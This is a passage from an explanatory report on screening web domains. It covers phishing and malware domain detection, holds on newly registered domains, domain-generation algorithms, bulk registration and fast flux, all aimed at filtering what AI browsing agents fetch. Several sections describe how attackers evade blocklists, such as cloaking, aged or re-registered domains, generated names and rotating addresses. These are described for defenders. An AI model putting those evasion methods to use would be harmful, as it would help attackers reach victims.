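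At a stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 99.7 per cent of the domains MANTIS flagged were malicious (its precision), and it caught 86.9 per cent of all malicious domains (its recall). It flags about 19,000 new domains a day.

The team ran this evaluation itself and counted a domain as malicious if at least five VirusTotal scanners flagged it. The harmless examples came from lists of popular sites, government and education domains, and less popular domains that no scanner had flagged. The malicious examples leave out domains that the scanners missed, so the recall figure doesn't show how many of those MANTIS would find.

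Precision also depends on how common malicious domains are in the test. In one of the test sets, 856 of the 2,993 labelled domains were malicious, or 29 per cent. With a recall of 86.9 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, that mix gives

precision = (0.29 × 0.869) / (0.29 × 0.869 + 0.71 × 0.001) = 99.7 per cent

With the same error rates, precision would be about 98.3 per cent near known bad addresses, where 6.3 per cent of domains are malicious. Across passive DNS as a whole, where only 0.2 per cent are malicious, precision would fall to about 64 per cent, so more than one in three flagged domains would be harmless. An operator can therefore trust such a model's flags much more near known bad addresses than across passive DNS as a whole.

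The team also followed 1,000 randomly chosen predictions from one day in September 2022. At least five scanners agreed with 47.7 per cent of them at first and with 70.3 per cent after two months, which supports the claim that MANTIS often flags domains before the scanners do. An expert examined the unconfirmed domains that still had a working page and found 12 false positives, for a precision of 98.8 per cent. This figure is generous because it counts domains that had vanished or had no content as correct predictions. The scanners never flagged 17.7 per cent of the 1,000 domains. If all of those were harmless, precision would be about 82 per cent.

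MANTIS detected domains registered in the past month an average of 3 days and 17 hours after they first appeared in passive DNS, while VirusTotal took more than eight days. Malicious domains typically take two days to appear in passive DNS, so MANTIS would detect them nearly six days after registration. This is an improvement for domains that last weeks, but most transient domains would be gone long before MANTIS could detect them.

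Shared hosting limits this approach. Many sites sit behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for its customers, so their domains point to Cloudflare's addresses, which hides the real servers. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten addresses serving the most attacker-owned domains belonged to Cloudflare, and the top two each served more than 230,000. Two domains at such an address may have nothing else in common. MANTIS also leaves out compromised sites and pages on web-hosting platforms, since their neighbours are mostly harmless. When Deniz and colleagues included both, the false alarm rate rose from 0.5 to 4.55 per cent.

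### From one address to a whole campaign

*PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) uses language models to find web addresses related to a suspicious one, work that a human investigator would do by hand. A supervising model reads past scans of the suspicious address and chooses which lead to follow, while other models examine the domain's history, IP addresses and certificates. The system then drafts seven to ten search rules, tests each on a small sample and keeps the best. In one case, the server had denied the scanner access to its page. The system combined that denial with the server's IP address into a rule that found 65 more web addresses.

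This matters because scanners often cannot read phishing pages. Many sites use cloaking, showing a harmless page to scanners and the phishing page to victims. In the test data, cloaking or access errors kept automated scanners from reaching the phishing content at 77 per cent of the addresses.

The developers, from Tokyo Metropolitan University and the Japanese company NTT, tested PhishLumos themselves. They used a public collection of 6,020 addresses from JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer emergency team, whose analysts check each address by hand, and grouped the addresses into 103 campaigns. When the system started from a single address, its rules covered 100 per cent of the known addresses in the median campaign and 93 per cent on average. The average fell to 56.6 per cent without the analysis of IP addresses and to 60.2 per cent without certificates. A run took about a minute and cost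 about 25 US cents.

The rules also matched 77,391 addresses outside the collection. At least one VirusTotal scanner flagged 80.5 per cent of these, a looser standard than MANTIS's requirement of five. The developers treat the other 15,000 or so as threats that the scanners missed, but some could be harmless sites that happened to match a rule. A check against top-ranking websites found no false positives, but this is weak evidence because the harmless sites most at risk of being wrongly matched are small ones on cheap hosting, which rarely rank that high.

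Chiba and colleagues also report that PhishLumos identified campaigns a median of eight days before JPCERT/CC confirmed them. This result needs caution because they must have reconstructed the lead from old records. The collection ends in March 2025, but the language model they used is dated 14 April 2025. If the system used scans made after a campaign became known, it had evidence that a live investigation would have lacked. The coverage figures depend less on timing and are a good reason to investigate related addresses whenever an operator confirms one bad site.

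### New domains and technical pages

All these methods suit phishing because phishers buy many domains and build similar sites on them. Someone who publishes weapons-relevant material may do neither. A technical document posted on a ten-year-old site creates no new registration and usually no new certificate, so a feed of new domains would not include it. An operator could find such a page through browsing agents' own fetches, however old its domain is.

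Expansion would be more useful when a listed source moves, because the new site may keep the old server, certificate or page design. Even then, a match is only a reason for a reviewer to open the page. If a university server hosted a weapons-relevant document, most of the other pages on it would be ordinary coursework, and blocking them would remove useful material without making anyone safer. Two pages on that server would have the same domain, certificate and internet address even if one was an undergraduate chemistry lesson and the other covered the same branch of chemistry in enough detail to help build a weapon.

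## What to do with domains too new to judge

Finding a domain soon after registration doesn't tell an operator whether to block it. On its first day, a domain may have no content, no visitors and no history of abuse. Some operators therefore block all new domains temporarily. This gives them time to judge each one, but it also blocks every harmless site of the same age.

### How a hold works

Spamhaus automatically puts newly registered and previously dormant domains on its Zero Reputation Domain (ZRD) list for 24 hours, as Branagh explained in *Newly registered domains* (2016) when the list launched. He reasoned that legitimate organisations rarely use a domain straight after registering it, while criminals do so to reach victims before anyone has analysed it. After 24 hours, Spamhaus removes the domain or, if other tests have found it malicious, adds it to another list, according to its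 *Zero Reputation Domains (ZRD) boost against fraud & phishing on your network* (2018).

A one-day hold suits phishing well. The average campaign in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted 21 hours, so a hold that began at the same time would cover all of it. A British email-security company that piloted the list told Spamhaus that the list cut the spam needing resource-intensive content scanning by about a third. Spamhaus didn't mention in its launch announcement how much legitimate mail the company also rejected.

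Some harmless senders end up on the list. Spam Resource (2023), a blog about email delivery, describes mail bouncing because the sender's domain was listed. Any mailbox provider that uses the full set of Spamhaus filters will reject mail from a domain less than 24 hours old.

A hold is much less effective against pages that stay up for years. Suppose the harmful content goes up when the hold begins. Under the exponential model used earlier, a one-day hold then covers 63 per cent of the exposure from sites that last 24 hours on average. For pages that last two years on average, a one-day hold covers 0.14 per cent and a 30-day hold only 4 per cent. A hold on such pages therefore does little unless someone examines them before it ends.

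### How long a domain counts as new

Other operators treat domains as new for very different lengths of time. In *URL Categories*, the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks recommends blocking domains registered in the past 32 days. Cisco treats a domain as new for 24 hours after any user of its Umbrella filtering service first looks it up. It advises customers to log visits to these domains at first without blocking them, because a significant portion of the domains are harmless.

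Cloudflare treats a domain as new for 30 days. Its *Domain categories* advises customers to allow or isolate new domains so that they don't block trusted ones by accident. Isolation means opening the page on a remote machine and sending the user only the display. Netskope, another filtering company, also prefers isolation, with blocking as its second option.

Two companies use newness mainly to decide what to scan. Fortinet puts an unfamiliar domain in a separate category for 30 minutes while it looks for malicious content. Akamai, which filters traffic for internet providers, treats a domain as newly observed if nobody in its data has looked it up in the past 60 days (Tilborghs and Ferreira, 2022, *Flagging 13 Million Malicious Domains in 1 Month with Newly Observed Domains*).

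| Operator | What counts as new | Window | Documented action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Newly registered or previously dormant | 24 hours | Blocks for customers who enable the list |
| Palo Alto Networks | Newly registered | 32 days | Recommends blocking, but a newly created filtering profile starts at "allow" |
| Cisco | First looked up by an Umbrella user | 24 hours | Reports visits and doesn't block by default |
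| Cloudflare | Newly registered, or first resolved | 30 days | Recommends allowing or isolating |
| Netskope | Newly registered | 30 days | Recommends isolating, or else blocking |
| Fortinet | First observed by Fortinet | 30 minutes | Scans, then marks as "Not Rated" if it finds nothing malicious |
| Akamai | Not looked up in the past 60 days | 60 days | Screens with detection rules and flags the matches |

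Customers can't always change how long a domain counts as newly registered. In *Newly Registered Domains configuration*, a thread on Palo Alto's support forum, the user timohill called the 32-day period excessive and asked for 14 days. The reply was that nobody can change the period, though customers can make exceptions for particular sites. Palo Alto also refuses requests to recategorise newly registered domains, so the owner of a harmless one has to wait for the period to end.

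Windows based on first lookups also miss the earliest visits. Cisco lets the first query through because its system has never encountered the domain, and the domain takes about five minutes or more to reach the list. That matters more for a technical document than for a mass phishing email, because a reader may need only one visit. A browsing agent's fetch tool could catch the first visit by keeping a record of known domains and treating any other domain as new before opening the page.

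An old site with few visitors can also look new. Cisco's *Upcoming Umbrella Security Enhancements* describes how the company rebuilt its category for new domains in August 2024, after customers complained of disruption when little-used domains suddenly became popular. The rebuilt system uses all of Cisco's passive DNS data instead of a sample. It also looks for new registered domains, whereas the old system often reacted to new host names under existing domains. Research agents may run into this problem often, because much specialist material is on obscure sites.

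### How many new domains are harmful

The highest estimate comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, which reported from 2019 data that more than 70 per cent of newly registered domains were malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work". The suspicious group included parked domains, which typically show only adverts or a placeholder, and sites with insufficient content. Many new sites fit those descriptions because their owners haven't built them yet. Only about 1.27 per cent of the domains were classed as malicious, which covered malware, phishing and the servers that control infected computers.

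The suspicious group also included domains classed as "high risk". According to Palo Alto Networks' *Security-Focused URL Categories*, a later document, the company classes unknown domains as high-risk until it has analysed them. If it already did so in 2019, some domains counted towards the 70 per cent only because the company had not yet analysed them.

Tilborghs and Ferreira reported that Akamai flagged 20.1 per cent of newly observed domains as malicious in the first half of 2022, counting only names that resolved to an address. That came to almost 79 million domains, or about 436,000 a day. Unit 42 counted about 200,000 new registrations a day in 2019, and even Spamhaus' latest count is well below 436,000. Many of the domains Akamai flagged were therefore probably old names that people rarely looked up, so the 20.1 per cent is a poor guide to how many newly registered domains are malicious.

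It is also hard to check how many of the flags were right. Most came from more than 190 rules that Akamai's researchers wrote, based on features such as the wording of the name and the reputation of its host. When Tilborghs and Ferreira looked for the flagged domains in a large outside database, 91.4 per cent were absent, and the database contained an assessment of only about one in 11,000. Akamai found 329 false positives among the 79 million, but it relies on customers to report errors, and few people are likely to report a domain that hardly anyone visits.

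In the same year, Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* described a detector that scanned 2.6 million newly observed domains a day and flagged about 2,300, or 0.09 per cent. Within 30 days, Palo Alto or another security company had confirmed 37 per cent of those as malicious. Akamai also studied newly observed domains, but the share it flagged was more than 200 times higher. Much of the difference must come from how each company selected the domains and how readily it flagged them.

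Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) reports that from October 2025 to March 2026, Spamhaus counted 46.9 million new domains and listed 2.15 million domains as malicious or suspicious. Some of the listed domains were older, so at most 4.6 per cent of the new domains were listed in that period. A year earlier, the upper limit was about 7.4 per cent, based on the 2.9 million malicious domains in Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update Oct 2024* (2025) and the 39 million new domains in Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2025).

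| Source and period | Domains studied | What counted as harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2019 | Registered or changed owner within 32 days | Malicious, suspicious or not safe for work | Over 70% |
| Unit 42, 2019 | The same domains | Malicious categories only | 1.27% |
| Tilborghs and Ferreira, 2022 | Not looked up for 60 days, and led to an address | Flagged, mostly by Akamai's own rules | 20.1% |
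| Unit 42, 2022 | First seen in traffic | Flagged by one detector | 0.09% |
| Interisle, 2025 registrations | Newly registered under generic endings | On a blocklist by mid-May 2026 | 10% |
| Spamhaus, 2025–26 | New domains visible to Spamhaus | Listed in the same six months | At most 4.6% |

Commercial interest may explain part of the spread in estimates of how many new domains are bad. Palo Alto sells the filter that Unit 42 recommends for blocking new domains, and Akamai sells protection based on its flags. But Spamhaus also sells a hold on new domains, and its figures imply that a low share are bad. Spamhaus also acknowledges in its report that a new domain is "not a bad domain per se".

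If blocklists miss harmful sites, their figures are too low. Even so, the claim that most new domains are malicious has little support. It is true only if empty sites, parked sites and adult content count as malicious.

### How many harmless domains a hold blocks

Spamhaus' latest count of new domains, in its *Domain Reputation Update April* (2025), is up from 43.5 million in the previous six months and works out at about 257,000 a day. This is an estimate rather than an exact count of registrations, because Spamhaus counts only the domains it can see and includes newly observed ones.

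If N domains appear each day, a hold of w days blocks N × w domains at any one time. If a share p of them are harmful, then

harmful domains held = N × w × p

harmless domains held = N × w × (1 − p)

If we assume that 10 per cent of new domains are malicious, which matches Interisle's figure, a one-day hold blocks about 231,000 harmless domains to stop 26,000 malicious ones. That is about nine harmless domains for each malicious one.

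Weapons-relevant sources are presumably much rarer. Nobody has published a count, but if we assume that one new domain in a million is such a source, a 30-day hold would block 7.7 million domains at a time to catch about eight. A shorter hold would block fewer domains at once, but it would still block almost a million harmless domains for each harmful one.

An operator could narrow the hold to domain endings with more abuse. Spamhaus had listed 17.5 per cent of all domains under .cfd but about 0.3 per cent of those under .com. Narrowing the hold this way would improve the ratio for phishing and spam, but there is no evidence that people who publish weapons-relevant material prefer the same endings.

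### How often an agent needs a new domain

Counting blocked domains can greatly overstate how much a hold disrupts agents' work. Agents wouldn't try to open most of the 231,000 harmless domains on their first day, so blocking those would have no effect on them. The better measure is how often an agent has a good reason to open a domain that young and can't get the same information elsewhere.

New domains can have legitimate uses, such as the product launches, conferences, new brands and personal sites that Unit 42 mentions. An agent that follows current events might also need the website of an inquiry or relief effort set up that morning. In many other cases the agent could use an established news site, or wait a day.

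A one-day hold on new domains could block few useful visits. To take invented figures, suppose agents open 10 million pages a day and one in 10,000 is on a domain less than a day old. The hold would stop 1,000 visits a day. If 200 of those were to necessary pages with no substitute, the loss would be 0.002 per cent of all visits. If visits were spread evenly over a domain's first month, a 30-day hold would block 6,000 useful visits a day. The real figure could be higher, because a site usually gains links and search traffic as it gets older.

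The share of harmful sites may also differ between visited and registered domains, because agents don't open domains at random. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the search results are more likely to include a weapons-relevant site than a random sample of registered domains is. A rate of one in a million could therefore be far too low for the new domains that agents try to open in response to such requests.

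An operator can test the hold by running it without blocking anything, as Cisco recommends. For every visit the hold would have stopped, the tool records the domain's registration date, when the operator first saw the domain and the kind of task. Reviewers then check a random sample to find out how often the page was harmful, how often the agent needed it and whether another source would have been enough.

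Showing that harmful visits are rare takes a large sample. If reviewers check n randomly chosen visits and find no harmful page, the true share of harmful visits is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. They would need 300,000 harmless results to conclude that the share is below one in 100,000. At 1,000 visits a day, that would take 300 days. A smaller sample is enough to estimate how many useful visits the hold would stop, so the operator will probably know that number long before knowing how many harmful visits it would stop.

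### Domains that outlast the hold

Attackers can avoid the extra scrutiny given to new domains by registering one and waiting to use it. In Unit 42's 2022 data, malicious domains started carrying traffic an average of 5.57 days after registration. A one-day hold starting at registration would have ended by then, while a 32-day hold would still have been in effect. But 152 of the domains the detector caught had been dormant for more than a year, longer than any window in the table.

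The attackers behind SolarWinds, a campaign that reached victims through a software company's updates, registered their control domain years before using it, as Israel Defense's *Why hackers love old domains* recounts. Unit 42 later built a detector for such domains, which rated 3.8 per cent of them malicious and another 19 per cent suspicious, according to TechRadar's *There are more malicious domains online than ever before*.

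The malicious share is three times the 1.27 per cent that Unit 42 found among newly registered domains in 2019. The samples are from different years and may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that a sudden burst of activity on a dormant domain deserves at least as much attention as a recent registration. Spamhaus can catch some of these domains because it lists previously dormant ones, but only after someone starts using them and only for a day.

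Attackers can also use expired domains to get around a hold. Unit 42 describes a domain that imitated an American payment network. It served a phishing campaign in 2020, expired in 2021 and was registered again on 13 March 2022. A 32-day hold would have ended in April, but Unit 42's detector did not flag the domain until 2 September, nearly six months after the new registration.

If someone buys a domain before the registry deletes it, the original registration date usually stays the same, so the domain doesn't look newly registered. In 2019 Unit 42 defined a new domain as one registered or transferred to a new owner within the last 32 days, but outsiders can't easily detect a transfer because registration records usually hide the owner's identity. Changes to the name servers or other details may be the only visible sign. A hold also doesn't protect against a harmful page that someone adds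 to an established website.

### Blocking, warning, waiting or reading the page

An operator doesn't have to block every new domain. Palo Alto's filter has five actions, from strictest to most lenient: block, override, continue, alert and allow. "Override" requires a password, "continue" lets the user click past a warning, and "alert" only records the visit.

A warning works only if someone considers it. A browsing agent that works alone may continue past the warning, so the tool would have to pass the decision to a person. That is practical for a few visits a day, but people who receive hundreds of warnings about harmless sites will probably start approving visits without looking.

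When a task can wait, delaying a page disrupts it less than refusing the page. The fetch tool can queue the page while the agent works on something else, then try again after a check. Fortinet's 30 minutes are enough for an automated scan, but a human reviewer might need a day. If the page isn't checked in that time, the delay only postpones a harmful visit.

Isolation, which Cloudflare and Netskope recommend, protects the user's computer from malicious code. It would not help with weapons-relevant text because the user can still read it.

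Closer inspection fits that problem better. Cisco routes some newly seen domains through a proxy, an intermediate server that examines the traffic, and uses the results to decide whether to classify the domains as malware. An agent's fetch tool could similarly download the page and have a separate program check the text before the model receives it. Cloaking fails if the program checks the same copy the model receives.

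Scanning costs money, which is why the British email company liked being able to reject mail outright. An agent service could limit that cost by scanning only pages on new domains, or 1,000 pages a day in the example above. If the program wrongly stopped 1 per cent of harmless pages, about ten visits a day would fail, including about two useful ones. A complete block would stop 200 useful visits. The program would also miss some harmful pages, and the operator would have to measure how many before relying on it.

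A hold still makes sense for new pages that the program can't read, such as damaged files and documents behind a login. These entries should stay separate from the list of domains that someone has judged harmful. SURBL's *Our Reputation Lists* describes a "fresh" dataset for new domains that is separate from SURBL's phishing and malware lists. Each customer can then choose a different action for new domains, and an entry can expire without anyone having to reverse a judgement.

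## Generated, bulk-registered and rotating domains

Some attackers expect to lose their domains and prepare replacements. They may write malware that computes thousands of possible names, buy hundreds of domains in a day, or keep one name and constantly change the servers behind it. List operators have to block the replacements without blocking harmless sites that have a similar name or share a server.

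### How malware generates domain names

Malware on an infected computer usually gets its instructions from a server that the attacker controls. If the malware contains a fixed domain name for that server, defenders can find the name and block it. A domain-generation algorithm avoids this weakness by producing many domain names from a shared starting value, or seed, and often the date. The attacker and the infected computers run the same algorithm, so they arrive at the same names without communicating.

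Suppose the program produces 1,000 names for 10 April, and the attacker registers one of them. Each infected computer tries the names and takes its instructions from the one that exists. The next day there is a new list. *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020) describes how the attacker pays for one name, while anyone who wants to cut off the computers by registering the names first has to buy every name on each day's list.

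### Conficker's 50,000 names a day

Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008, is the best-known case of generated domains. Its first two versions each generated 250 names a day. Researchers soon recovered both algorithms and began registering the names before the attacker could. According to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009), buying all 500 names would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. The security company Support Intelligence paid for many of the early registrations itself (Piscitello, *Conficker Summary and Review*, 2010). In February 2009 the registries of .com and four other endings agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees.

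Within weeks, the attacker responded with a new version of Conficker that generated 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains, most of them country codes (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009, *Conficker C Analysis*). Each infected computer picked 500 of the names at random and tried each one once. A single registered name would therefore reach about 500/50,000, or 1 per cent, of the infected computers in a day.

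Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses another name for the worm, gives the same figure but calls it idealised because some computers will be offline. It also estimates that an attacker who registered one name a day would reach a third of the computers within a month. That estimate is slightly high, because if each computer makes a new random choice of names every day, the share reached after 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent.

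The defenders had a much harder task. If they left m names open and the attacker registered all of them, the share of computers reached in a day would be

share reached = 1 − (1 − m/50,000)⁵⁰⁰

| Names blocked | Names left open | Computers reached in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 5 | 5% |

Blocking 99 per cent of the names would thus have achieved almost nothing against an attacker willing to register 500 domains.

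ICANN staff had less than three weeks to contact more than 100 country-code registries and send each one its own list of names. Ritchie (2009), of the Canadian registry, told an ICANN meeting that the registries had been unprepared, with no mechanism or policy for blocking names. Some refused to act without a court order. Piscitello notes that even a one-day wait for an order can be too long when the list changes daily.

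Most registries eventually cooperated. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the defenders blocked every name on 1 April 2009, the first day the new version of Conficker looked for instructions. This is doubtful, because the review also reports that a few registries thought the blocking broke their national rules.

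On 10 and 17 March the defenders missed two domain names belonging to the older versions, and more computers upgraded to the new one. These misses cannot explain every upgrade, since Porras and colleagues date the first upgrades to 4 March.

Conficker's attacker could also bypass the domain system, because computers with the new version could pass files directly to each other. In April the attacker used this route to install fake antivirus software. By October 2009 about seven million computers were still infected with some version of the worm. Nearly all the defenders interviewed for the Rendon Group's review thought they had kept the attacker from controlling the infected computers, but nobody knows how hard the attacker tried. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale.

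The defenders needed the registries because they were trying to protect people who used no blocklist. A company that only wants to protect its own network can load the day's 50,000 names into its resolver without registering any of them. Patsakis and Casino (2019), in *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, write that the number of generated names makes blocklists useless. That is too strong when someone has recovered the algorithm, since 50,000 names is only about a fifth of the new domains Spamhaus counts each day.

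### Listing names in advance

For *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (2016), Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues rebuilt the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants and computed the domain names they would produce. They used historical data from DomainTools to find which of these more than 18 million names anyone had registered. The names reliably identified the malware family that generated them, so a network's owner can learn from a match what has infected a computer as well as what to block. They also built DGArchive, a database that supplies generated names before the malware starts using them.

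*Open SESAME* (2023) explains that attackers can disguise their code to make recovering the algorithm that generates their domains slow and difficult. Even a fully understood algorithm may depend on information that doesn't exist yet. The Bedep malware, for example, used currency exchange rates as its seed, so nobody could compute its domain names far ahead.

Malware can generate domain names that harmless sites already use. One of the names the Conficker worm generated for 13 March 2009 belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have slowed down or failed under traffic from millions of infected computers. The airline redirected the domain to the defenders' servers. Blocking the name would have stopped the worm's lookups but also cut off the airline's site.

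This problem was much larger with Avalanche, a hosting service that criminals rented to run malware, phishing and spam. Authorities from 30 countries shut it down in November 2016. Every year afterwards, they had to deal with the domain names its customers' malware would generate next, because infected computers kept trying to contact them. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, put the total at more than 4.3 million names over four rounds. Almost all were unregistered, so the registries could simply block them.

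The few thousand generated names that were already registered were the hardest to classify. Excluding domains that security organisations had taken over, investigators had to judge 2,542 registered domains in 2017 and found 1,397 (55 per cent) harmless. In 2018, 1,014 of 1,416 (72 per cent) were harmless. A blocklist that included every generated name would have wrongly blocked most of these domains. Some of the algorithms joined dictionary words together, and others produced strings so short that they were often real words or abbreviations.

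Le Pochat and colleagues trained a model to separate the attackers' registered domains from legitimate ones. The model used records such as registration data, rather than evidence from visiting the sites, because a visit might alert the attackers. Features based on timing were the most useful. With investigators judging the hardest cases, the method was 97.6 per cent accurate on the 2017 and 2018 domains, and it reduced manual work by 76.9 per cent in 2019. If the same accuracy held for the 5,998 domains classified in 2019, about 144 decisions were wrong, each of which could have closed a legitimate site or left a domain under the attackers' control.

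A blocklist can limit the damage from such errors by setting an expiry date for each generated name. Avalanche malware generated some names that were valid for only one day and others that were valid indefinitely. The entry for a one-day name can expire after that day, so a harmless site with that name would be blocked for a day instead of months.

### Recognising generated names by their form

When nobody has recovered the algorithm, software can try to recognise the names it produces. Random strings contain unusual sequences of letters, and an infected computer makes many failed lookups because most of the generated names don't exist. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) compared several classifiers on failed lookups from a real network, mixed with names from DGArchive. The researchers' own neural network had a very low false positive rate and identified which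 algorithm had produced a name better than earlier systems did.

Attackers can avoid detection by generating domain names that look ordinary. Patsakis and Casino studied malware that combines dictionary words into names that seem to have been chosen by a person. *Real-Time Detection of Dictionary DGA Network Traffic using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that general-purpose detectors often miss such names, because most of the malware families available to the detectors' developers generate other kinds of names.

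As with MANTIS, even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags when a classifier judges every new domain. Failed lookups provide useful extra evidence on a company network, but they only show that a computer is already infected. For a weapons-relevant list, the form of a name is even weaker evidence, since a name may look random or sensible whether or not the site contains hazardous material.

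### Names bought in bulk

Phishers also generate domain names by program, but unlike malware operators, they buy the names instead of leaving most of them unregistered. They need many working domains at once because each one may stop working soon after a blocklist adds it.

Mashood and Nabeel grouped 1.36 million attack domains by registrar and creation date. They defined a batch as any group of five or more, and 77.9 per cent of the domains belonged to one. The largest batch had 2,168 domains, all registered through NameSilo on 6 February 2026. Names within a batch were often short strings of letters and digits that differed by a single character, which suggests a script generated them.

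Mashood and Nabeel's definition is loose and probably counts some unrelated domains as batches. A large registrar sells thousands of domains a day, so five attackers who each bought one there on the same date would count as a batch. Lim and colleagues also required the domains to be registered at the same time and to have similar names, measured by how many single-character edits turn one into another. Their method therefore misses any batch whose names look different from each other. Only 7.9 per cent of their phishing domains qualified, but their data includes compromised sites, which the attackers did not register. Among the domains that attackers had registered themselves, the share was about 12 per cent.

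Older studies reviewed in *INFERMAL* suggest that bulk buying is common. One found that 80 per cent of spam domains were registered in groups, and another linked 80 per cent of malicious registrations under .eu to 20 campaigns. In a third, researchers used registration patterns shared with a few known malicious domains to infer others, and 73 per cent of the inferred domains eventually appeared on blocklists.

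An operator who finds one bad domain in a batch should therefore check the rest, but the remaining 27 per cent in that third study are a reason not to block them all automatically. Attackers can also avoid this kind of detection by spreading their purchases over several days. The Avalanche malware operators needed few working domains, so 93.5 per cent of their malicious registrations in 2017 and 2018 were in groups of fewer than ten made through the same registrar on the same day.

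### What attracts abusive registrations

*INFERMAL* examined why phishers prefer some registrars and domain endings to others. It collected 14,474 domains that phishers had registered and that appeared in phishing feeds between August 2023 and January 2024, along with the prices, services and checks offered at the time. Nearly half the domains cost $2 or less. The study then estimated how each feature related to the number of phishing domains at each combination of registrar and ending.

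| Feature | Associated difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Programming interface for opening accounts or registering domains | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each extra dollar of discount | +49% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Checks of email or phone details before purchase | −70% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

A programming interface lets a script search for and buy domains without a person filling in forms, so it plausibly attracts bulk buyers. But these figures are associations and are probably a poor guide to what would happen if a registrar changed one feature. The model does not include registrar size. A large registrar is likely to have more phishing domains because it sells more, and it may also be more likely to offer an interface. The result for free certificates is another reason for caution, since it is hard to see why a phisher would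 avoid them.

In the team's second model, which compares phishing domains with legitimate ones, the differences are much smaller. A discount of $10 is associated with 13.8 per cent higher odds that a domain is malicious, and restrictions with 19 per cent lower odds. The ordinary registration price has no clear effect. This suggests that many features that attract phishers also attract other customers.

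The researchers also tested the registrars' checks. Twenty-six of 31 registrars emailed customers to confirm their address, but only six verified phone numbers. None objected to a long random string as a domain name, and only two stopped the researchers from adding names containing well-known brands to the basket. One registrar automatically suggested a fake Facebook login domain as suitable for an official login page.

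The phishing domains stayed up for an average of 61 minutes after a blocklist added them, or 70 minutes if the researchers had also reported them to the registrar. Affinito and colleagues found far longer removal times, but *INFERMAL* includes only domains suspended within a month, which leaves out the slow cases. Faster suspension was not associated with fewer phishing registrations, perhaps because attackers can steal some passwords within an hour.

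### Rules for registrars and registries

Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries of generic endings to act against abuse, according to *INFERMAL*. The contracts don't bind country-code registries, though some do more than the contracts require. The registries of .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious names at registration, and the Danish registry checks customers' identities. Such measures may only move abuse elsewhere. When the Chinese registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and demanded more documents, spammers switched to other endings.

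A rule on linked registrations could require registrars to check a customer's other domains after suspending one for phishing. Registrars have account and payment records to check, whereas outsiders have to guess which domains are linked from dates and similar names. An attacker could still split the purchases among several accounts, and four of the 31 registrars in *INFERMAL* let customers open accounts automatically.

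### Fast flux

With fast flux, the domain name stays the same while the internet addresses behind it change rapidly. The addresses often belong to infected computers that relay traffic to the attacker's real server. Some attackers rotate the domain's name servers too. Several governments issued a joint advisory about the threat in April 2025.

A blocklist of IP addresses fails against fast flux because the addresses change so often that each entry is soon out of date. It may also block the owner of an infected home computer long after the attacker has stopped using it. Symantec notes that a domain entry keeps working because visitors still have to look up the same name. A domain-generation algorithm keeps changing the domain names instead, so domain entries go out of date. Avalanche used both techniques.

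| Technique | Domain entry | Address entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fast flux | Keeps working | Soon out of date |
| Domain-generation algorithm | Works until the malware moves to new names | Works while the server keeps its address |
| Both together | Works until the malware moves to new names | Soon out of date |

A browsing agent's fetch tool can check the domain name before it connects, so a listed site would get past the check by changing its name, but not by using fast flux alone to rotate its IP addresses.

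### Sites that readers have to find

Malware can use unreadable domain names that change every day because a program computes them. A website for human readers cannot easily do this, because after each change its readers would have to learn the new name somewhere, old links would stop working, and search engines would have to find the pages again. Someone who moves a weapons-relevant source will therefore probably keep something that connects the old site to the new one, such as a similar name, a redirect, an announcement, links from related sites or the same text.

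Each of these can also help the list operator find a listed site's new domain. A fetch tool can record where the site redirects. A reviewer can check the places where the site's readers would look for news of a move, and search for distinctive passages from the old pages. Shared servers and certificates can give further leads. This is easiest if the operator saves the relevant details when first listing a site, because the old pages may be gone by the time anyone looks for a successor.

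The operator would still find some moves hard to follow, such as when a site's owner announces the new address only in a private group. A browsing agent that relies on public search probably wouldn't find the site either, at least until other pages linked to it, but a user from the group could give the agent the address. An agent that can run code could also compute generated names if the user supplied the algorithm, and the operator would need the same algorithm to list those names in advance.

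Bulk registration is probably a more realistic problem, since anyone can put copies of the same document on 50 cheap domains, and listing them all would take 50 entries. A fetch tool that compares a page's text with text from listed pages could stop exact copies on domains the operator has never seen, though a rewritten or translated version might get through.

The argument that successors are easier to trace is based on how readers find websites, not on measurements of weapons-relevant sites. An operator can test it by tracking listed sites that close and recording how many reappear, how long it takes to find each one, and which clue led to it. The operator should also check whether agents reached any of the new sites before it found them, because a successor that takes a week to find may have been open to agents for most of that week.

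## Reviewing and removing entries, and the staff it takes

After finding a suspicious site, a blocklist operator has to decide whether to list it and when to remove it. Spamhaus leaves most of these decisions to software. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that lists web pages showing child sexual abuse, uses trained staff to assess every page. Its work is also the closest published case of staff reviewing hazardous material every day.

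### What turns a candidate into an entry

Spamhaus calculates a reputation for each domain from many factors and builds its Domain Blocklist from the results. A domain with no history starts with a poor reputation, because Spamhaus has found that unknown domains are much more likely to send spam than known good ones. A domain also loses reputation if its website or name servers are on a network that tolerates abuse, so a harmless site can lose reputation because of other sites on its network. A domain has to match several criteria to be listed, so a poor starting reputation presumably isn't enough by itself.

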